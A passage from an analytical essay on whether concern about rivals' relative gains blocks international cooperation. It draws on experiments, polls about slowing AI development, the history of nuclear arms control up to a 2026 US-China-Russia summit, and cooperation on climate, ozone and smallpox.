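Promises followed the same pattern. When the threshold was known, 98% of players paid at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% paid less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who knew the threshold were more trusting, because they could see that the others had strong reasons to keep their word.

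Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. In theory there is a limit, and they found that behaviour changed sharply around it. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the limit is reached when the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of about 16 chips. In that range, one chip cuts the chance of disaster by about 6 percentage points, which is worth roughly the €1 it costs. So research that narrows down where a danger begins could do more for cooperation than research that shows how terrible the danger would be.

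### Polls about AI

Recent American polls on AI come closer to combining a shared danger with a real rival. In a September poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

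Opinion divides when the question mentions falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Many of them, especially Donald Trump's voters, also wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China. These polls differ in wording and in whom they reached, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

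Even the Politico result doesn't reveal anyone's r. Some people may oppose a slowdown because they want their country to be first, and others because they fear what China would do with a lead. Still others may think an American slowdown would hardly reduce the danger if China carried on, which a person with an r of zero could reasonably believe. Pollsters could separate these motives by asking half the sample about a slowdown by the United States alone and the other half about one that China matched and inspectors checked. If opposition disappeared in the second half, the explanation would be p and trust in the inspectors.

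Respondents also disagree about who is ahead now. More than a third of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey named China as the world leader in AI (Seth, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, July 2026). To them, "falling behind" may mean falling further behind. All of these polls surveyed Americans, and Chinese respondents might weigh the same choice quite differently.

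### From respondents to governments

A student risking €15 for an hour faces much lower stakes than a cabinet deciding about nuclear weapons. Governments also negotiate for years, employ experts and can inspect one another. The most serious gap is that nobody in the collective-risk games could use their winnings to hurt anyone. If Powell is right that concern about relative gains comes from the danger of attack, the game's design removed most of that concern. The trade surveys have a real rival but no shared disaster. To test the combination, an experimenter could let the richest player at the end of a collective-risk game seize part of the others' money, and see whether groups still reach the target when the risk of loss is 90%.

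Some of the other complaints about these methods have good answers. Yeung and Quek cite studies in which Mechanical Turk workers were at least as attentive as students, and their conclusions held when they reweighted their sample to match the American population. They add that respondents who did not believe the scenario would have made the measured effects smaller, so the true effects may be larger. Barrett and Dannenberg never told their players that the game was about the climate, and argue that their results therefore apply equally to other dangers with a threshold, such as the overuse of antibiotics.

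Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 162 results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between them. This weakens the objection that officials think differently from the public. Even so, officials may respond in the same direction as citizens but less strongly, and we can't learn a government's r from any of these studies. The arithmetic of the unknown threshold applies better to governments because it doesn't depend on who is playing.

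Public opinion also limits leaders who do not share it. In Yeung and Quek's survey, support for lifting import limits fell by nearly 11 percentage points when respondents learned that China would gain more. A president who did not care about relative gains but needed those voters would have to bargain as if r were higher.

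## Did relative gains block the control of nuclear weapons?

No participant in the games and surveys faced a shared disaster and a dangerous rival at the same time. Nuclear weapons involve both, because a nuclear war could ruin each side and a lead in weapons might let one side coerce the other. Governments have been trying to limit these weapons since 1946, and their failures and successes can be compared. Concern about relative gains is the likely obstacle when a government keeps refusing limits even though it can check compliance, argues over each side's share, accepts once the terms are evened out, and drops its objections when war becomes too destructive to fight.

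### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine in all. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once this system was working, but Baruch set no date for that.

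Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban the bomb, and its parties would destroy all stocks within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, the veto would stay, and discussion of international controls would come afterwards.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The Soviet Union opens its mines and plants | The United States destroys its bombs |
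| What comes later | The United States gives up its bombs | Governments discuss inspection |
| Result if the plan collapses halfway | Only the United States has bombs, and it knows more about Soviet industry | Nobody has bombs, but Soviet work may have gone on unseen |

Either order could have deterred a government that cared only about its own payoff. Suppose a completed plan is worth 4 to each side, and the side that moved first loses 10 if the plan collapses halfway. A government asked to go first should refuse if it puts the chance of collapse above about 29%.

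Even if the plan had been fully carried out, the United States would have kept an advantage over the Soviet Union. American engineers knew how to build a bomb and could have done it again faster than anyone else if the international authority had broken down. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the State Department study on which Baruch based his plan, tried to deal with part of this problem by recommending that the authority spread its plants among countries, so that no state could get far ahead by seizing those on its own soil. Knowledge was harder to spread, and Washington meant to release it in stages. Moscow could also expect America's friends to outvote it in the new authority, as they did in the UN.

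Better terms probably would not have changed Stalin's mind. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later the UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

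Stalin's determination to build a bomb overlaps with relative gains as an explanation for the failure of nuclear control, though it is sometimes offered as an alternative. He reportedly told the men running the Soviet project that the American bomb had destroyed the balance of power. A leader who wants a weapon because his rival has one is worrying about relative position. But if Stalin would have wanted the bomb even under an effective ban, no division of the gains could have satisfied him, and the negotiations could hardly have succeeded.

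The American refusal is easier to explain by fear of cheating. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, which settled the question of who should go first. Washington and most of the commission still refused, because the Soviet plan left the plants in national hands and relied on periodic inspection. The indicator based on the cost of war doesn't help here, since a stock of nine bombs had not made war unthinkable.

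### When inspection is itself a threat

The Soviet government disliked the prospect of foreign inspectors, whatever the order of the steps. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of objection is the main reason governments seldom limit their weapons. They say fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a government can dispel that fear by giving the other side enough access to check for itself. An explanation must also account for why governments don't give that access.

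In their model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. B will keep to a ban if

(savings from the deal) × (chance that cheating comes to light) ≥ (chance of success) × (gain from success) − (cost of trying).

The savings are what A and B would otherwise waste on an arms race or a war, and B stands to lose at most that much if A catches it cheating. This version leaves out the model's small discount for time. Suppose the savings are 10, a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in any one period, and trying costs 0.5. To deter B, A must detect cheating at least 25% of the time if success would gain B 30, and at least 45% of the time if it would gain B 50. A ban on a weapon that could transform the balance of power therefore needs much closer monitoring than a modest limit on a common one.

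A may be able to monitor B closely enough with its own spies and satellites. Otherwise B has to let in inspectors, who may also learn where B's other weapons are or how badly its army is supplied. If they learn too much, A will do better by attacking or building up than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to let them in. No deal is possible when A needs more access to be reassured than B can safely give. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off there is always a deal that both prefer, however tempting cheating would be, because A could watch B closely enough at no risk to B.

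Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. Its government had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the UN's inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

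Their other cases involve great powers. Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count while they were under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspection would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and convince France that a British guarantee was worthless. Governments could make the battleship treaty because they could check compliance without inspectors, but a dispute over shares helps to explain why it ended. The treaty allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States, and Japan left the system in the 1930s after the others refused it parity.

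The United States and the Soviet Union overcame their reluctance to accept inspections when they negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but officials in Washington decided they could not accept their own proposal when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. Verification was difficult because one Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two had the same first stage. The Americans designed a sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish the missiles as they left without revealing how they were built. Soviet leaders decided that their generals feared embarrassment more than the loss of military secrets.

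Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, leaving neither with any missiles of the kind it banned. A government that measured relative gains by what each side gave up would have refused those terms, but one that compared what each side would have left could accept them.

Domestic politics may also have mattered. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible because it creates uncertainty about a rival's future policy. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed round of INF talks and the successful one.

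Coe and Vaynman's theory is a direct alternative to the claim that states reject deals because the other side gets more. In their model, state A can make up for an uneven bargain by conceding on other disputes, and they note that their results do not depend on how the two states divide the savings. Grieco would object, as he did to Fearon, that one can't assume states will negotiate away the difference in gains.

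It conflicts much less with Powell's version, in which a gain matters if the rival can use it to win a war. The information inspectors collect is a gain of that sort. This information also meets Fearon's two conditions, because A cannot commit itself not to use a secret and cannot hand it back. When the CIA studied disarmament proposals in 1951, it tried to determine which side would gain more military advantage from information that inspectors picked up incidentally. Its analysts were weighing relative gains from the inspections, whatever they thought about the terms of disarmament.

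### The test ban and the agreements of 1972

By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth. It harmed people whether or not their own country tested. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958, but they could not agree on underground explosions, which instruments abroad could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered two or three. Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as espionage.

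The three governments then set aside underground tests, which they could not agree on, and in August 1963 signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well. The treaty also left the two sides little to quarrel over, because it set the same rule for both and let both keep improving their weapons.

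Relative gains still came up when the US Senate debated the treaty. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that confining Soviet tests to underground sites would prolong America's technological lead. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing. The two superpowers also shared an interest in holding back China, which had not yet tested a bomb. China denounced the treaty as a fraud and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

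Limits on the weapons themselves took longer. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, or SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Coe and Vaynman credit the change to satellites. The negotiators restricted silos and submarines because satellites could detect those but not the missiles inside them.

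But American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although they had improved greatly by 1972. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American force with several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union had. By 1972 the Soviet Union had passed the United States in launchers. A government worried about relative gains would refuse a freeze in 1964 and accept one in 1972, even if its satellites were equally good in both years.

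The 1972 limits were unequal on paper:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range land and submarine missiles, at most | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit, about three times the Soviet number | No limit |
| Warheads | No limit, more than twice the Soviet number | No limit |
| Missile defence interceptors, at most | 200 | 200 |

Soviet negotiators had wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, but the Americans had refused. The final terms left out aircraft and let each side keep its advantage. The United States had also begun putting several warheads on one missile, which the Soviet Union had not yet managed. A separate accord, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each.

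Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, was not satisfied with offsets. His amendment to the resolution approving SALT I asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35, and it became law in September 1972. Two years later President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, also set equal limits. The Senate never approved it, and hopes of approval ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

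Jackson's demand looks like a clear case of concern with relative gains, and equal terms did meet it, at least on paper. But he was objecting to a count that put the United States behind even though it led in warheads. The equal ceiling of 1974 was also higher than the number of missiles and bombers the United States then had, so it hardly restrained the Americans. A count that leaves out half the weapons may matter to senators simply because equal numbers are easy to explain to voters.

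Powell's reasoning suggests that the superpowers could agree in 1972, after failing in 1946, because war had become far more destructive. In the invented example with territory worth 20, a state certain of winning gained 10 before counting its losses from fighting, so no lead can make an attack worthwhile once those losses exceed 10. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so the losses from war would have far exceeded any gain. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, made the same argument to reporters in 1974, when he asked what anyone could do with strategic superiority at such numbers of weapons.

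It also explains why the agreement on interceptors accompanied the one on missiles. Suppose each side would lose 12 in a war, so no lead is worth having. If one state then builds a defence that cuts its own loss to 4, a lead of 3 raises its expected winnings by 6 and makes an attack worthwhile. Limits on defence kept war ruinous for both sides, which made unequal numbers of launchers easier to accept.

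Powell's explanation is incomplete, because if leads had stopped mattering, neither side had much reason to keep building, yet both did. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads, and the Soviet Union soon began fitting several to each missile, as the Americans had. Planners on each side feared that a large enough lead might one day let the other destroy most of its missiles on the ground, which would again make war less destructive for the attacker. Between 1964 and 1972, satellites improved, the Soviet arsenal grew and the ability to retaliate became stronger, so we can't tell from the success of SALT I which change mattered most. Wolfsthal (2020) argues in *Why Arms Control?* that the verified agreements probably kept the arms race from getting worse, not that they ended it.

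### New START, China and the Shenzhen meeting

The last treaty in this line was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, the equal limits Jackson had wanted. It expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump let it lapse without trying to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits in the meantime. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

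The stated reason for that refusal was that the deal would have limited the United States while China went on building weapons. Uneven terms between the two parties cannot explain it, because the deal was equal. Fear of cheating might explain part of it, because inspections had stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Snidal argues that extra states make an unequal deal easier to accept, but in this case a third state made an equal deal harder to accept.

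Russia had its own reasons for holding back from talks, and they had little to do with numbers of weapons. The United States had broken off its strategic dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia (*Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, 2026).

China's case looks most like a refusal over relative gains. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Beijing has traditionally held that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. In October its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should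 make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

On the morning of 19 November, Trump described what sounded like an offer. He said the Chinese would stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts. Taking 5,000 and 600 as round figures, the terms compare as follows:

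| Terms | United States | China | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at today's numbers | 5,000 | 600 | 8.3 |
| The United States cuts 2,000 and China stops | 3,000 | 600 | 5 |
| Both have equal numbers | 600 | 600 | 1 |

If Trump reported the offer accurately, China was willing to stay far behind, which fits a state that wants a force too large to destroy better than one determined to match its rival. Suppose a surprise attack could destroy nine in ten of either side's warheads. China would have 60 left and the United States 500. An American missile defence able to stop 60 warheads would then leave China unable to retaliate, while a Chinese defence of the same size would still let through 440. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has been building defences since. China therefore has good reason to care about numbers even if it does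 not want to be ahead, and limits on defences might reassure it more than cuts in American warheads would.

The offer may also have been a bargaining move, since Beijing could expect a refusal. Trump told a news conference the next day that he would find it difficult to agree to halve the American arsenal, and that a deal among the three powers would still leave other countries with nuclear weapons. He thought China could catch up within ten years, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026). That would take about 440 new warheads a year. A government that expects to grow stronger has an incentive to wait, whatever its r, because it can demand better terms later.

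Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits China too. A small force survives partly because the other side doesn't know where it is, so inspectors who located 600 warheads could do more damage than inspectors who located 5,000. Real negotiations would distinguish the two explanations. If China agreed to a ceiling and then balked at inspections, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be the main obstacle. The ratio would be the main obstacle if satellites could do most of the checking and China still refused any ceiling below the American one.

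Such negotiations have not begun. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes on 19 November, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, including one on producing petroleum products and one on the International Criminal Court. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of the weapons, but they set no limits or timetable.

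Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Those five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts. A promise to talk doesn't require any state to give up warheads, so concern about relative gains gives no government a reason to refuse it.

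Xi's published remarks contained one possible sign of movement. They called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, did not repeat the demand that the larger powers cut first. This is weak evidence of a shift, since Li had made the demand only a month earlier.

Little has followed so far. *Kommersant* (2026) reported that the day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that formal talks would start, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, but that the meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. On 25 November the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed, possibly including nuclear risks, according to the news site Life.ru (2026). Trump gave no date for talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal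 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the Group of 20 summit of large economies.

Disputes over other issues can end arms control talks before the two sides discuss numbers of weapons. American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 they have met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings to discuss an American accusation that China has resumed nuclear testing.

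Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could check much of a freeze on missiles and bombers, which would reduce the need for inspectors. But a freeze now would hold China at about an eighth of the American total. The Soviet Union refused a similar proposal in 1964, when it was behind, and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up.

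## Did relative gains block action on climate, ozone and disease?

Nuclear weapons endanger everyone but also give their owners power over other states, which refrigerants, exhaust gases and viruses mostly do not. If states worry about a rival's gains because they fear attack, as Powell argues, that worry should seldom stop them from protecting the climate or the ozone layer.

The record is mixed. Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, compared cooperation on climate change, ozone depletion and trade. He modeled many states that care about relative gains and can produce a *non-excludable* good, such as a stable climate, which nobody can withhold from a state that did nothing to provide it. He then built a matching model for excludable goods such as open trade, since governments can deny low tariffs to outsiders. The models implied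 that states should cooperate more on trade and ozone than on climate. After reviewing other explanations, Grundig found that they had done so, and he concluded that global warming is among the cases neorealism can explain.

An invented example, much simpler than his models, shows how the three issues differ. Ten equal states can each make an effort that gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Nine have already agreed. The tenth values an outcome at its own payoff minus r times the average payoff of the others.

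| Issue | Cost of the effort | Tenth state joins | Tenth state stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, with outsiders shut out | 3 | 7, others 7 | 0, others 6 | 7 − r |
| Ozone | 0.1 | 9.9, others 9.9 | 9, others 8.9 | 0.9 − r |
| Climate | 3 | 7, others 7 | 9, others 6 | −2 − r |

The tenth state joins the trade agreement whatever its r is. It joins the ozone treaty unless its r is above 0.9, and it stays out of the climate treaty even if its r is zero.

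That order matches Grundig's prediction, but a theory without relative gains predicts the same order. Concern about rank affects the climate case only when the other states can respond. If all ten would stop cooperating as soon as one did, a state with an r of zero would cooperate as long as it valued each round at 0.22 or more of the one before. The threshold rises to 0.42 when r is 0.5 and to 0.81 when r is 0.9. So relative gains can make a climate agreement harder to sustain, but low cooperation on climate isn't good evidence that they did. Three issues are also very few to test a theory on, especially when they differ so much in cost.

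Adding states weakens concern about relative gains in Snidal's model but not in climate cooperation, because every state shares in a better climate. An EU-funded research project listed in the CORDIS database started from this objection to Snidal.

### Kyoto and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is an obvious place to look for states refusing to cooperate because others would gain more, and Vezirgiannidou (2008) analysed it in those terms in *The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains*. The treaty set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries but not of developing countries, including China and India. The American target was 7% below the 1990 level.

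The US Senate had objected to this division five months before the conference. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Byrd–Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound industrial countries without also setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but ratifying a treaty takes the votes of 67 senators. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 and never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing both of the Senate's reasons.

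The resolution's demand for limits applied to every developing country, rival or not, although including China sounds like concern with a rival's gain. It cited lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy prices, and did not mention military power. China's economy was then about a ninth the size of America's. Powell's reasoning would predict little worry about relative gains under those conditions, while Grieco's would predict some.

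Fear for domestic industry can explain the same demand. Suppose emission limits would cost American industry 10, including 6 from business moving to countries without limits. If those countries also accept limits, the cost falls to 4. A senator who ignored China's payoff would still insist on Chinese limits to save the 6. Relocation would also offset part of the emission cuts, since the factories would keep emitting abroad.

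The treaty may not have been a net gain for both sides. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated at the time that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates leave out much of the risk of catastrophe, and Nordhaus later raised his figures for climate damage. But a government that believed them would have refused even if it cared nothing about relative gains (an r of zero), because that concern can only block a deal the government would otherwise want.

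Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, go further and doubt that fear of other countries' free-riding explains much climate policy. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials, and found the evidence for the free-riding model weak compared with its influence. They argue that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty, and that the decisive conflict is inside each country, between groups that climate policy would hurt and groups that it would help. This fits what happened after the American exit. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto in 2002, and the EU opened a carbon market in 2005, although their largest competitor had left.

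On this view, the exemption for China gave American opponents of the treaty a popular argument, but coal companies, carmakers and unions would have fought emission limits anyway. The unanimous vote slightly supports this view. John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for the resolution along with senators who wanted none, so the 95 senators can't all have had the same motive.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied to Aklin and Mildenberger in the journal that had published them. The example of the ten states suggests one weakness in Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. In that example, the tenth state is better off by 2 if it stays out, whether nine others join or none do. A simple free-rider like this ignores what others do, so governments' ignoring one another's policies is not evidence against free-riding. The European carbon market is better evidence against it, because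 simple free-riders would not have built that market.

Refusing to act unless others do, as the Senate did, may also be a poor way to get them to act. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. The experiments tested whether one government's promise to act if others did would raise support for ambitious policy abroad. Only unconditional promises raised support.

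Money was a second source of resentment. Kyoto let companies in rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count them towards their own targets, and many of those projects were in China. Purdon's *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) argues that such transfers raise concern about relative gains and may lead prudent states to keep their resources at home. In the United States, the complaint was that a climate treaty would move enormous wealth to China. Anand's *The Importance of Being Factual* examined the market data and found little or no evidence for this claim. The worry may still have been sincere, since a government can refuse a deal because it fears a gain that its rival would never have made.

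### The United States and China since Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the division that the Senate had objected to. Each country sets its own target and does not have to meet it. A government that dislikes its share can choose a smaller one.

President Donald Trump nevertheless announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which he said was less about the climate than about other countries gaining a financial advantage. That is a complaint about relative gains, but Trump could have removed the supposed disadvantage by lowering the American target. Doubt about the danger of climate change explains the exit better. In a speech to the UN in September 2025, Trump called climate change a "con job", and a leader who believes that has no reason to accept a climate agreement on any terms.

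President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. Trump began a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month the administration said it would also leave the 1992 framework convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding had been the legal basis for federal limits on the gases, and its removal left the United States with few national climate rules.

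China had more reason than any other country to respond to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement by doing less. Under the national pledges of the early 2020s, an American exit removed nearly a third of the promised cut in world emissions, while a Chinese exit would have removed about an eighth. Yet in September 2025, while the United States was withdrawing, Xi Jinping announced China's first target for an absolute reduction in emissions, 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035. The cut is small for the world's largest emitter, and China might have offered more if the United States had stayed, but it did not abandon its own effort because its rival had.

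It also had a commercial reason to carry on. Chinese firms make more than 80% of the world's solar panels and most of their components, so every country that cuts emissions by building solar power is a potential customer. In this case, a government's concern for its rank can be a reason to favour climate action.

The strongest sign of relative gains in climate policy comes from American trade policy, not treaties. The Biden administration wanted Americans to buy electric cars, but in 2024 it put a 100% tariff on Chinese ones, the cheapest in the world. It made its own climate goal more expensive in order to keep a rival from gaining. Relative gains were not the only motive, since the tariff also protected carworkers in Michigan during an election year, and officials worried about the data that Chinese cars might collect.

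The Kleinman Center's *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry* notes that the two largest emitters are also the main rivals, and predicts that their rivalry will complicate an already daunting problem. Orgland's 2020 master's dissertation, *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations*, compared the ozone treaty with Kyoto and Paris and predicted that relative gains would cause more trouble as dominance by one power gave way to direct competition. The car tariff fits that prediction. The American exits from Paris don't fit it well, because Trump's objections were much the same in 2017 and 2025, although China had grown stronger in between.

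### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs. By 1990 they had agreed to stop using CFCs entirely. Every UN member has since joined, countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

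The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. When benefits exceed costs by that much, a state has reason to act without waiting for others, and it would have to care a great deal about a rival's gain to hold back. Substitutes were also within reach. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

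Concerns about relative gains did come up. Some Europeans suspected that Washington was pressing for controls because American firms were ahead on substitutes. The Soviet Union would not accept a base year that ignored factories in its current five-year plan, so the treaty let it count them. Small adjustments to the terms settled these disputes between commercial competitors and between Cold War enemies.

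Poorer countries had a stronger complaint. They had used few CFCs, and China and India each wanted refrigerators for about a billion people. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out until the parties created a fund in 1990. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. It pays the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. This offsets a loss without making the recipient richer, so even a donor with a high r has little to resent.

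Sheeran's *Side Payments or Exemptions* compares such payments with Kyoto-style exemptions. Exempting developing countries can make a treaty inefficient, because many of the cheapest cuts may be in those countries, while payments can bring in governments that would otherwise lose by joining. But the ozone fund began at about $80 million a year, whereas in 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year for climate action in poorer ones, more than a thousand times as much. A sum of that size going to China would worry even an American who hardly thought about relative gains.

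The protocol also punished countries that had not joined by restricting trade with them in CFCs and some products containing them, the subject of *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*. In the example of the ten states, a trade penalty of 0.5 on outsiders raises the advantage of joining the ozone treaty to 1.4 − r, which is positive at any r up to 1. For the climate treaty, the penalty would have to be at least 2 when r is 0 and at least 3 when r is 1. The European Union is now trying a mild version of such a penalty. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods have had to pay for the carbon emitted in making them.

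### Smallpox and biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox at the height of the Cold War. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the eradication campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. It made slow progress until 1967, when the WHO intensified it under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money, staff and better vaccination equipment. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

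The United States and the Soviet Union had already eliminated smallpox at home, so each supported eradication mainly to end its own spending on routine vaccination, which it could do once no country had the virus. The whole campaign cost about $300 million. As in the stag hunt, every country with smallpox had to succeed, and neither superpower could gain by leaving the work to the other and letting the campaign fail. Progress was also easy to see, because a country either had cases or did not.

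Smallpox vaccine was also safe to give a rival, but the virus could be used as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the programme kept producing smallpox as a weapon after the disease was eradicated. Eradication had made the virus more dangerous, because fewer people were immune each year. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the last known samples, and WHO members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them.

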